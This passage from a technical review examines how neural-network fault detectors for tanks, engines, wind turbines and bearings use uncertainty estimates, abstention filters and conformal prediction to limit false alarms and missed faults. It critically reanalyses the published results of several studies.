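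The results differ on fault-free data, where an alarm from any residual is a false alarm in the ordinary sense. The full rule cut the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 1.2% on the tanks, from 15.0% to 3.7% on the truck and from 2.5% to 0.5% on the engine. Nearly all of this reduction came from the adaptive threshold. Adding the filter made no difference on the tanks and lowered the truck's rate only from 3.8% to 3.7%. The fault-free test data probably resembled the training data, which left the filter little to remove. If so, the experiment barely tests the filter on a healthy machine in a new operating condition, which is where engineers most want it.

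Misses are less common for a whole system than for one residual, because a second residual may respond where the first does not. The full rule raised the system's misses from 14.2% to 16.8% of samples on the tanks, from 34.6% to 38.4% on the engine and from 36.5% to 50.9% on the truck. The truck data have ten samples a second, and a clogged filter stays clogged, so missing more samples may only delay its detection. The comparison does not include detection time, so the length of any delay is unknown.

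Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rule improved overall performance in all three systems, citing an aggregated detection error that fell from 4.2% to 1.1% on the tanks. For each true fault, this measure multiplies the probability that the system raises an alarm by the probability that the logic eliminates a candidate it should keep. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore score a perfect zero. The drop is good evidence that, with the rule, the system misleads the engineer less often about the location of a fault, but it cannot show that the system detects more faults. The miss rates indicate that it detects fewer.

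### Faults that the filter discards

Misses rise because a fault also produces unfamiliar inputs for a network trained only on data from a healthy machine. Suppose a network predicts a pump's outlet pressure from its flow and motor current. A badly worn seal changes the flow, which takes the input outside the training range. The ensemble members then disagree, and the filter discards the sample with the large residual. One of the truck's residuals behaved this way in an example the team published, where a fault it should detect set off both alarms and out-of-range warnings.

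On the two tanks with the adaptive threshold, residuals without the filter responded to 77.0% of the samples they should have, and residuals with it responded to 56.2%. If both versions used the same trained networks, these published rates imply that the filter discarded 27% of the correct alarms. The same calculation works for false alarms and for a second filter that the team tested, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training inputs and rejects anything outside it.

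| System | Filter | Correct alarms discarded | False alarms discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | Ensemble | 27% | 76% |
| Two tanks | One-class SVM | 29% | 80% |
| Truck exhaust | Ensemble | 25% | 15% |
| Truck exhaust | One-class SVM | 6% | 32% |
| Petrol engine | Ensemble | 22% | 44% |
| Petrol engine | One-class SVM | 15% | 1% |

A useful filter should discard a much larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. Both filters did so on the tanks. On the truck, the ensemble discarded a larger share of the correct alarms than of the false ones, so discarding alarms at random would have been better. The SVM did the same on the engine.

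The team's explanation is that ensemble members disagree only about inputs that influenced their training, so an input can drift far without raising the epistemic score if the networks learned to ignore it. The SVM uses every input, but its boundary becomes unreliable when there are many. The engine has more signals than the other systems, which fits this explanation, although three systems are too few to test it.

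Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot distinguish a change of operating point from a fault, and that it could make detection worse where faults cause most of the unfamiliar data. They suggest two partial remedies. Engineers can often choose which signals a network takes as inputs and which one it predicts, and that choice affects how far a fault pushes the inputs out of range. They can also train each network on recordings of faults elsewhere in the machine, because the part that the network covers was still working normally. The second remedy requires fault data, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

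How serious the discarded alarms are also depends on what the plant does with an "out of range" result. If the plant only logs it, the fault remains undetected. If the result triggers an inspection, a sample counts as missed only when it causes neither an alarm nor an "out of range" result. The miss rates then cannot exceed those without the filter, which are 23.0% on the tanks, 64.0% on the truck and 58.0% on the engine. By the same reasoning, a residual would respond to faults it should ignore at least as often as without the filter, for example on at least 9.1% of the samples from the tanks.

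The filter then no longer reduces the number of interruptions, but it still changes what they mean. An alarm rules out some candidates, while an out-of-range warning prompts an inspection without ruling any out. In the experiment, many of those inspections would have been worthwhile because the machine had a fault somewhere. Unnecessary inspections would come from healthy machines in new conditions and from the roughly 14 routine warnings a day, so a plant would probably inspect only after the warnings had persisted for a while.

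### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

*Uncertainty Quantification for Full-Flight Data Based Engine Fault Detection with Neural Networks* (2022), a study of aircraft engines from the University of Stuttgart and the engine company MTU, reached the opposite result, that a filter for unfamiliar data made the detector find more faults. A network predicts the mean and variance of measurements taken every second throughout a flight, based on the flight conditions, power setting and control settings. The detector divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation, combines the results into one distance and smooths it. It then counts the seconds in which the distance is above a limit, and reports a fault if the count for the flight exceeds another limit.

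Before the count, the filter removes seconds with a score below a chosen limit. The score is based on five control settings: the engine, wing and tail anti-icing, the bleed configuration (air taken from the compressor) and the airflow to the cabin. For each setting, the team calculated the share of training data from the same phase of flight that had the current value, then multiplied the five shares together. For example, if tail anti-icing is on during a climb, as it was in 1% of the training data from climbs, and each of the other settings has a share of 90%, the score is $0.01\times0.9^4 = 0.0066$. With the tail anti-icing off, it is 0.65.

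The training flights were in summer, when anti-icing was seldom on. During a later healthy flight, the measurements fell outside the predicted two-standard-deviation range while the tail anti-icing was running.

The team added simulated faults to 200 later flights of the same engine and searched for the three limits that detected the most faults at a given false alarm rate. When they allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of healthy flights, the filter raised the average detection rate by a factor of 2.8. It also reduced the number of outlying seconds needed for an alarm by a factor of about 6.9.

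A made-up example shows why. Suppose 190 of 200 healthy flights have fewer than 60 outlying seconds, and the other ten, which used tail anti-icing, have 400 each. To keep false alarms to one flight, an unfiltered detector needs a limit of 400 outlying seconds, so it misses a fault that causes 300. Once the filter removes the anti-icing periods, the limit can fall to 60. The detector then reports the fault even if the filter also discards 100 of the fault's 300 outlying seconds.

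Mohammadi and colleagues did not adjust the residual threshold when they added their filter, so the filter could only remove alarms and misses could only rise. They explain that matching the false alarm rates would have meant tuning on the evaluation data, and they wanted to design the detector from healthy data alone. That restriction is sensible for a new machine, but it leaves open whether a stricter threshold alone would have reduced false alarms as much with fewer added misses.

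The two filters also depend on different data. A worn compressor does not switch on the anti-icing, so a filter based on control settings is unlikely to discard its effects. In the simulation, the fault cannot affect this filter at all, because the Stuttgart team changed the engine measurements but not the recorded control settings. A real fault in a bleed valve might change both.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The team seems to have tuned the limits on the same flights and simulated faults that it used for the results, and the filtered version had three limits to tune instead of two. Even if the flights were independent, one false alarm in 200 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.35% at 95% confidence. Detection was much poorer for faults that began late in a flight. The detector found fewer than 35% of those starting in the last quarter, mainly because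 the predicted variance is large during descent and landing.

### Widening the threshold without abstaining

A detector can also use its uncertainty without ever abstaining. Zgraggen, Pizza and Goren Huber (2022), in *Uncertainty Informed Anomaly Scores with Deep Learning*, monitored the temperature of a gearbox bearing in a wind turbine over four years. Thirty networks predicted it from the wind speed, outside temperature, power output and rotation speed. The team drew one value from each network's predicted distribution, and took the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of the thirty values. The anomaly score of a measured temperature $y$ is

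$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the predicted probability of a temperature below $y$, so only overheating produces a high one. The detector reports a fault above 0.9999, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations. If the pump example used this formula, a reading 0.8 bar too high would score 0.9995 at the familiar load and only 0.71 at the unfamiliar one.

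To create unfamiliar conditions, the team trained a second set of networks on three summer months. In winter the residuals were much larger even though the turbine was healthy. A conventional score, based on the spread of the residuals in training, set off many false alarms. The new score avoided most of them.

They then compared the scores by average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds. With summer-only training, the new score reached 0.71, the conventional score 0.68, and a version that used only the predicted noise 0.67. With a full year of training data, the new score reached 0.75 and the conventional score 0.74. The new score's advantage is small but appears mainly with summer-only training, as it should, and it seems to come from the disagreement among the networks.

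The labels behind these figures are weak because the team had no record of which readings were faulty. It labelled a reading as faulty if its residual exceeded the 95th percentile in a conventional ensemble trained on a full year. By this rule, about 5% of readings would count as faulty even in a turbine that never had a fault. The average precision therefore measures how well a score agrees with a better-trained detector. This is a reasonable substitute for testing false alarms in winter, but it provides little evidence about real bearing damage.

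Zgraggen and colleagues consider scoring every reading and discarding none a central advantage. This suits an operator who wants a continuous health index. But in winter a bearing has to overheat more before the alarm sounds, and nothing tells the operator that the detector has become less sensitive. For a safety function, it would be better to report the current threshold as well, so the operator can see which faults the detector could still find.

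### Entropy thresholds for classifiers

A classifier has no residual, so its rule usually applies one limit to the entropy of its averaged class probabilities. The detector abstains when the entropy exceeds that limit. Jalayer and colleagues compared two ways of setting the limit.

The quartile-based threshold comes from a standard test for outliers. The engineer calculates the entropy of familiar validation samples and finds the lower quartile $Q_1$ and upper quartile $Q_3$. The limit is

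$$\tau_1 = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

With quartiles of 0.01 and 0.05 bits, for example, the limit would be 0.11 bits. If entropies followed a normal distribution, this limit would flag about 0.35% of familiar samples. In practice, a well-trained classifier produces entropies near zero for most familiar samples and high entropies for a few, so the quartiles and the limit are very low. Jalayer and colleagues' best ensemble flagged 10.3% of familiar samples, about thirty times the share expected under a normal distribution.

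Their alternative chooses the limit $\tau_2$ with the highest F1 score on a validation set that contains both familiar and unfamiliar samples. With unfamiliar samples as the ones to find,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unfamiliar samples flagged, $FP$ the number of familiar samples flagged and $FN$ the number of unfamiliar samples not flagged. In every one of their tests with a withheld class, this gave a higher limit than the quartile rule, and so fewer flags of both kinds.

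The F1-based threshold requires examples of unfamiliar data, and the results depend on which examples the engineer has. In the team's tests, the validation set contained the same withheld class as the test set, which is impossible for a fault that has never occurred. The threshold for their best ensemble ranged from 0.0016 to 0.088 across the six withheld classes, partly because the networks were retrained for each one. The F1 score also depends on how common unfamiliar samples are. Familiar samples outnumbered unfamiliar ones five to one in the experiment, and a threshold chosen at that ratio is too low for a machine on which unfamiliar samples are rare.

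### The review load

In tests on bearing vibrations with one class withheld from training, the best ensemble flagged 97.5% of unfamiliar samples and 10.3% of familiar ones with the quartile-based threshold. With the F1-based threshold, it flagged 89.1% and 1.8%. When there are five familiar samples for each unfamiliar one, the quartile-based threshold gives nearly two correct flags for each false one. If only 10 of 10,000 windows were unfamiliar, the same rates would give about 10 correct flags and 1,030 false ones.

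| Threshold | Unfamiliar windows flagged | Familiar windows flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile-based | 9.75 of 10 | 1,029 of 9,990 | 0.9% |
| F1-based | 8.9 of 10 | 180 of 9,990 | 4.7% |

The quartile-based threshold gives about 1,030 false flags for 10 correct ones. If a technician takes ten minutes to check a flag, checking them all takes about 173 hours, compared with 31 hours for the F1-based threshold. The quartile-based threshold finds 0.84 more unfamiliar windows on average than the F1-based one but adds 849 false flags, or roughly 1,000 extra checks for each extra window found. For half of the flags to be correct at a 97.5% detection rate, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of familiar windows.

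Jalayer and colleagues recommend the F1-based threshold for practical use because it limits manual checks, but allow that the stricter one may suit critical applications. Neither threshold would be workable if a person had to check every flag, because 10,000 consecutive windows of the study's vibration data, at 43 milliseconds each, cover only about seven minutes.

Detectors for such data therefore have to combine flags over time, as the Stuttgart detector does when it counts outlying seconds. A detector might, for example, call for a check only when at least eight of ten consecutive windows carry a flag. If false flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 10.3%, about one in two million groups of ten windows would trigger a check by chance, while ten unfamiliar windows in a row would almost always trigger one. But false flags are not independent, and a healthy machine that moves to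 a slightly unusual speed may produce them continuously for an hour. Combining windows therefore removes isolated false flags with little drawback, but hardly reduces those caused by a lasting change in conditions. The engineer has to measure the remaining rate of false alarms on long recordings from healthy machines.

A language model can read maintenance records alongside sensor data, but if a plant used one to review the remaining flags, it might dismiss correct alarms as well as false ones. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven language models on 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant with six possible diagnoses. The models were right 64.7% of the time on their own and 77.4% with a conventional classifier's verdict in the prompt, while the classifier alone was right 83.3% of the time. In the 295 cases where a model's first answer was wrong and the classifier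 was right, the model failed to correct itself 140 times. The study tested diagnosis, not the dismissal of alarms, so it is only indirect evidence of this risk.

### How maintenance staff respond to false alerts

A flag helps only if someone acts on it. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that false alerts strain confidence in these systems and that aircraft maintenance companies are changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

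*Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), by Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes how Boeing deals with the problem in a catalogue of thousands of alerts. An airline can accept an alert, reject it or let it expire, and Boeing treats a high share of rejected and expired alerts as a sign of poor performance. It calculates how many alerts were correct only for the worst performers, because the calculation requires removal records and logbooks. The paper recommends retiring alerts that stay below a minimum standard, since keeping them leads to fatigue and distrust among operators.

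This is a practical way to manage a large catalogue, but it measures what operators do with alerts, which may not reflect whether the alerts are right. Sindewald and colleagues mention that a shortage of spare parts or a gap in the data can make a good alert look bad. If only one in a hundred flags for a rare, dangerous fault is correct, operators will reject nearly all of them, and the alert will look like a candidate for retirement even if the one correct flag prevents an accident.

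If a missed failure costs 99 times as much as an unnecessary intervention, the cost formula $c = c_F/(c_F+c_M)$ puts the alarm threshold at a 1% probability of failure. At that probability, 99 of every 100 interventions would find nothing wrong. Maintenance managers may expect far better odds. In an article from NBAA, the US business aviation association, Suresh Narayanan, who heads the maintenance company Jets MRO, says that action typically begins when a model predicts a 70–80% probability of failure within a set period, when a trend approaches the manufacturer's limit, or when several related measurements get worse together. By the same formula, waiting for a 70–80% probability minimizes expected cost only if an unnecessary intervention costs 2.3 to 4 times as much as a missed failure. That may hold for a part that is expensive to replace and harmless when it fails.

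## Guarantees from held-out data: conformal prediction and bounds on accepted outputs

The alarm and abstention limits described so far came from an assumed noise distribution, a percentile of the training data or a search for the best score, and none comes with a proof of how often the detector will be wrong. Conformal prediction sets its limit using held-out labelled data, and one assumption about those data lets us prove a bound on the error rate. The proof holds even for a bad network, because poorer predictions lead to vaguer answers rather than more errors.

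### From class scores to a set of labels

Take a bearing classifier with four classes: normal, ball fault, inner-race fault and outer-race fault (the races are the rings that the balls run between). A conformal detector returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set should contain the true label at a chosen rate. For 90% coverage, the permitted error rate is $\alpha = 0.1$. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

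1. Train the network on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on $n$ labelled calibration samples that it did not train on. The score of each is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true class, so a bad prediction has a high score $s_i$.
3. For a new sample, calculate the same score $s(y)$ for every label $y$, as if that label were the true one.
4. Turn each score into a p-value, the share of scores that are at least as high, counting the new one:
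$$p(y) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s(y)\}}{n+1}$$
5. Keep every label whose p-value is above $\alpha$.

Suppose 19 calibration recordings have the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.95. A new recording then gives the following.

| Label | Network's probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set? |
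|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Inner race | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Ball | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.10 | No |
| Outer race | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.05 | No |

The detector returns "normal or inner race". Step 5 amounts to keeping every label with a score of at most 0.80, the 18th smallest calibration score. In general, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. If that rank is larger than $n$, no cut-off exists and the detector keeps every label. With these 19 recordings, a detector set to 96% coverage would return all four labels every time.

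### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration recordings and the new recording together would not change their joint probability. Independent recordings from the same machine under the same conditions satisfy this. Because the network trained on none of the 20 recordings, shuffling them only shuffles their scores. If there are no ties, the score of the new recording's true label is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set omits the true label only when that score is among the two highest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

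Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same counting argument to show for any $n$ that

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true label in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit again requires that scores do not tie.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. If the network's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the true label 90% of the time, because they would be large. A rule that ignores the recording and includes each of the four labels with 90% probability also has 90% coverage, with an average of 3.6 labels per set. A conformal detector is informative only to the extent that its sets average fewer than 3.6 labels.

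### What the average leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new samples. A plant has only one calibration set, and the actual coverage with that set may be higher or lower. With 19 calibration samples, coverage falls below 80% for about one calibration set in twelve. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 samples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

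Averaging over samples matters more for safety. Suppose 5% of recordings come from faulty bearings, and the network gives "normal" a probability of 99% for every recording. Nearly all calibration scores are then 0.01, so the cut-off is 0.01 and every set contains only "normal". Coverage is 95%, above the target, but the detector misses every fault.

Nor does the guarantee apply to one particular recording, since the 90% describes the procedure that produced the set.

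### Calibrating each class separately

The usual remedy for missed classes is to compare each label's score only with calibration samples of the same class. The p-value for "ball fault" then depends on how the network scored recordings of real ball faults. The coverage guarantee holds for each class, so the sets contain "ball fault" for at least 90% of ball faults, on average over calibration sets. Because the guarantee no longer depends on how common faults are, a calibration set with 15% faults can be used for a machine on which faults are far rarer, provided that each type of fault looks the same in the calibration data and on the machine.

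In exchange, every class needs its own calibration samples. A class needs about $1/\alpha$ of them, or its label will be in every set (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The exact minimum is $1/\alpha-1$, which is 9 at an error rate of 10% and 99 at 1%. If a plant has recordings of only 40 ball faults and wants a 1% error rate, every set will include "ball fault", so the detector can never return "normal" alone. The guarantee doesn't cover fault types missing from the list of labels.

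With class-by-class sets, the detector can report "normal" if that is the only label in the set, report "faulty" if the set contains only fault labels, and abstain otherwise. A healthy bearing can cause a false alarm only if its set omits "normal", and a ball fault can pass as normal only if its set omits "ball fault". Each of these errors therefore has probability at most $\alpha$, and a weak network mainly increases the number of abstentions.

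Healthy data are enough to limit false alarms, but not missed faults. Angelopoulos and Bates treat limiting false alarms as outlier detection and set the alarm threshold at a high quantile of the scores from held-out healthy data. In the residual detectors of Mohammadi and colleagues, the score could be the residual divided by its predicted standard deviation, and the calibrated quantile would replace the fixed multiplier of 2.576. If the score is the largest such ratio across all residuals, the limit applies to false alarms from all residuals combined.

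### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Without assumptions about the machine, dividing the data further, by load and temperature as well as fault type, cannot produce a useful guarantee for each individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, a method with guaranteed coverage at every input must include each label, right or wrong, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With four classes and 90% coverage, its sets would average at least 3.6 labels, no better than the rule that ignores the recording. A prediction interval for a pressure would have infinite expected width.

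The proof uses a case so rare that the data will almost never contain it. For any input $x$ and label $y$, suppose the machine produces exactly $x$ with true label $y$ one time in a million. A dataset of 1,000 samples has at most a 0.1% chance of containing this case, so the method will almost always behave as if the case never happens. But coverage at $x$ requires the set to include $y$ at least 90% of the time. The method must therefore include $y$ at $x$ at least 89.9% of the time even on a machine where the case never happens. Making the case rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%.

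Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker target: coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the data. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\delta$. For example, guaranteeing 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10% would require 99.5% coverage overall, and therefore much wider intervals. They proved that no method can do substantially better.

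Useful guarantees therefore need either groups chosen in advance, such as fault types and load bands, or an assumption about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several relaxed targets, one of which assumes that the scores come from a mixture of distributions. Assuming that pressure changes smoothly with load is reasonable for many pumps, but a safety claim based on this assumption has to include a justification for it.

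### A test on two bearing datasets

Mei, Li and colleagues applied conformal prediction to fault detection on a new machine. They trained five small image-recognition networks on pictures of bearing vibrations from one university's test rig and tested them on bearings from another's, using the same four classes as above. The networks were right only 24% to 36% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Their prediction sets still reached the target coverage at every risk level, whichever rig supplied the training data. The team presents this as evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

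Mei and colleagues split the labelled test data from the second rig in half, calibrated on one half and measured coverage on the other. The coverage is unsurprising because the shift was between the training data and the calibration data, and the proof makes no assumption about the training data. Coverage near or above the target confirms that the calculation was correct, but the experiment does not test what happens when a calibrated detector moves to a machine without labelled data.

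To get the same result, an engineer would need labelled recordings of every fault type from the new machine, and these might be more useful for retraining. In the experiment by Li, Tu and colleagues, 600 samples from a new shaft speed were enough for about 90% accuracy, although a small change of speed is a milder shift than a different rig.

The sets were also too large to help much. At a risk level of 10%, they averaged 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels, depending on the network and the direction of the test. Including labels at random would give an average of 3.6, and three of the ten averages were above that. The other seven were lower, so those networks had learned something that carried over, but even the best ruled out only about one label per recording.

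Mei and colleagues turn a set into a verdict by reporting "Faulty" if it contains any fault label and "Normal" if it contains only normal labels. They state that the probability of a false alarm on a healthy machine is at most $\alpha$. In their proof, however, they count a false alarm only when the set omits the true label, "normal". A set such as "normal or inner race" includes the true label but still produces the verdict "Faulty". With one normal class and three fault classes, every set of two or more labels contains a fault label and therefore produces that verdict.

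Their published set sizes show how far false alarms can exceed the limit. If a share $q$ of the sets has two or more labels, the average size is at most $4q+(1-q)$. The largest average at the 10% risk level was 3.843 labels, so $q$ must have been at least 94.8% in that case. If a quarter of the test recordings were healthy, as seems likely from the balanced design, the rule reported at least 79% of them as faulty. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate above 10% in six of the ten cases. The team measured coverage and set size but not false alarms, so the problem did not show up in their results.

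A smaller gap is that the theorem concerns healthy machines, but coverage averaged over all classes does not imply coverage for the normal class. The engineer can close both gaps by calibrating "normal" on healthy samples alone and reporting a fault only when the prediction set omits "normal". With networks this weak, most sets would then contain "normal" alongside fault labels, so the detector could seldom distinguish healthy machines from faulty ones.

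### A limit on missed faults

For safety, calibrating on the faulty class is most useful. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for systems that warn drivers of a collision or a robot's operator of a failed grasp. Applied to a fault detector, the method collects the fault probabilities that the network assigned to $n$ known faults and raises an alarm for any new sample that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. By the ranking argument, the next fault scores below all $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, so 19 known faults give a miss rate of 5%.

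The conformal method needs only 19 faults for a 5% claim, while the binomial bound needs 59 without a miss. However, the conformal claim has no confidence level. It holds only on average over the cut-offs that different sets of 19 faults would have produced.

| Limit on the miss rate | Known faults needed for the limit to hold on average | Known faults needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
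| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 19 faults, the cut-off has a 14% chance of missing more than 10% of faults. Luo and colleagues consider the average claim suitable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, since failures can be correlated. A plant with 50 similar pumps is more like the fleet, because a cut-off that misses too many faults affects every pump. To certify a miss rate at a stated confidence level, the plant needs the larger numbers of faults.

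The guarantee does not depend on how good the network is, but the number of false alarms does. If the network gave one of the 19 faults a fault probability of 0.1%, the detector has to raise an alarm whenever the probability is 0.1% or higher, which may include most healthy samples. Luo and colleagues kept false alarms below 1% in many of their tests.

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that come in degrees. Angelopoulos and Bates use it to limit the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses. For bearings, the loss could be the share of a faulty bearing's windows that the detector misses, so that each bearing counts once however many windows it provides. The engineer lowers the alarm threshold until the average loss on $n$ calibration bearings is at most

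$$\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

With 50 faulty bearings for calibration and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those bearings must be at most 8.2%. The expected loss on the next bearing is then at most 10%. The method requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss, which is true of misses. But the limit applies to the average loss, so a detector could meet it while completely missing one bearing in ten.

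### Bounds on accepted verdicts

When a detector can abstain, its users need a guarantee about the verdicts it does give, and coverage over all samples does not provide one. Suppose a detector produces prediction sets for 1,000 recordings, and the plant acts only on the 200 sets that contain a single label. If 60 of those are wrong and 40 of the other 800 sets omit the true label, overall coverage is 90%, but 30% of the verdicts the plant acts on are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to fix this by calibrating only on samples that the same selection rule would have accepted.

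Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a procedure that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts at a stated confidence (in this example, a 2% limit at 95% confidence). The engineer starts with a high confidence threshold and uses the held-out verdicts above it to calculate a binomial upper bound on the error rate. The engineer then lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the bound each time, until the bound exceeds the limit. The detector uses the last threshold that passed.

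| Minimum confidence | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 34 | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The detector would accept verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90. The order of the search matters because, if the engineer tried many thresholds in any order and picked one that passed, each attempt would be another chance for a threshold to pass by luck.

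In this result, a sample-level score determines which verdicts the detector gives, and the certified number is a model-level error rate for those verdicts. The score does not have to be a correct probability, but if it ranks errors badly, few or no verdicts will pass.

A bound on the error rate among all accepted verdicts can hold even when the detector misses many faults, because most samples are healthy. The bound should therefore apply to the share of faults that the detector accepts and calls normal. Engineers can limit that share by calibrating on known faults, as Luo and colleagues do. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to control two rates together. In their example, the system abstains on at most 5% of familiar samples because it mistakes them for unfamiliar ones, and its prediction sets contain the correct label for at least 90% of the rest. Neither figure measures how many truly unfamiliar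 samples the system would catch.

*Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal p-values to decide when a network should abstain. The networks predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a set time. Each prediction has a credibility, which is the highest p-value of any label, and a confidence, which is one minus the second highest. For the bearing recording in the first table, these would be 0.25 and 0.85. A second classifier learned from held-out errors which combinations of the two to reject, and it rejected every wrong prediction in five of six simulated systems. The team could generate as many labels as it needed because a model checker or simulator can determine the right answer for any state, but few plants have such a source for real faults.

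### When new data differ from the calibration data

Exchangeability can fail even without a change in operating conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested intervals with a target coverage of 95% for the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines. With whole engines held out for calibration, split conformal prediction covered 96% of cases on new engines. With random rows held out, so that each engine contributed to both training and calibration, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst range of remaining life. The underlying model, a set of boosted decision trees, was more accurate on engines it had trained on, so the calibration scores were too low for new ones. Splitting random windows from the same few pumps between training and calibration would cause the same problem.

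For a real change in conditions, the best-known repair is weighting. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration samples come from low load and 10 from high load, but the pump now spends half its time at each. The engineer gives each low-load sample a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each high-load sample a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, then takes a weighted quantile of the scores. This restores the guarantee at a cost in precision. The effective number of samples is

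$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{277.8} = 36.$$

Weighting assumes that the engineer knows the new mix of inputs, that the calibration data include every condition in it, and that the same readings still mean the same thing. If the pump runs at a load that is absent from the calibration data, the new sample's own weight dominates and the interval becomes infinite, so the method in effect abstains. In the hardest shifts tested by Lawal and colleagues, a weighted method abstained on 85% of points on average. Better estimates of the weights might not help much. Under a milder shift, replacing the estimated weights with the exact ones raised abstentions from 26% to 28%, because the main problem was the small effective sample.

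The method gives no such warning when the meaning of the readings changes. Lawal and colleagues trained and calibrated on engines with compressor wear and tested on a fleet in which some engines had a worn fan instead. The sensor readings overlapped, so the weights stayed moderate and the method gave results for 63% of the points. Its coverage on those points was 97%, but the proof no longer guaranteed it.

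Other methods allow gradual drift of any kind. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for calibration samples with normalised weights $\tilde w_i$:

$$P(\text{true label in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ measures how far the distribution has moved since sample $i$, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Suppose a plant records one calibration sample a day and $\epsilon_i$ grows by 0.001 for each day of age. Equal weights on the last 100 days could cost up to 10 percentage points of coverage, and equal weights on the last 20 days only 2. But 20 samples give a much less stable cut-off. In practice nobody knows $\epsilon_i$, so the engineer chooses the window by judgement and the bound has no definite value.

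Online adaptation makes no assumption about how the data change. After each outcome, it adjusts the working error rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next sets larger. Adding up the steps over $T$ outcomes gives

$$\text{average error}-\alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

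The working rate cannot drift far below 0, where the sets contain every label and errors stop, or far above 1, where the sets are empty and every outcome is an error. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the average error is within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 outcomes, whatever the data. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the errors could all fall in the same week or all on the same type of fault.

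### What a plant can check

Rolling windows and online adaptation both need the true value soon after each prediction. A residual detector gets it because the sensor measures the actual pressure a moment later. But recalibrating on recent residuals assumes that the machine was healthy when they occurred. If a seal wears slowly, the effects of the wear enter the calibration data and the threshold widens to accommodate them. Sadeghi Garmaroodi and colleagues warned of this problem with thresholds that adapt too quickly.

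The true labels for a fault classifier come from inspections, and inspections mostly follow alarms. When the detector raises no alarm for a faulty bearing, nobody records an error, so $e_t$ is missing in the cases that should lead to larger prediction sets. An online method that counts every case without an alarm as correct would gradually shrink its sets.

Without labels, a plant can still compare new inputs with old ones, but that comparison may be a poor guide to how much coverage has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks that went through the same change at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard measures of shift detected a change in all eight, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

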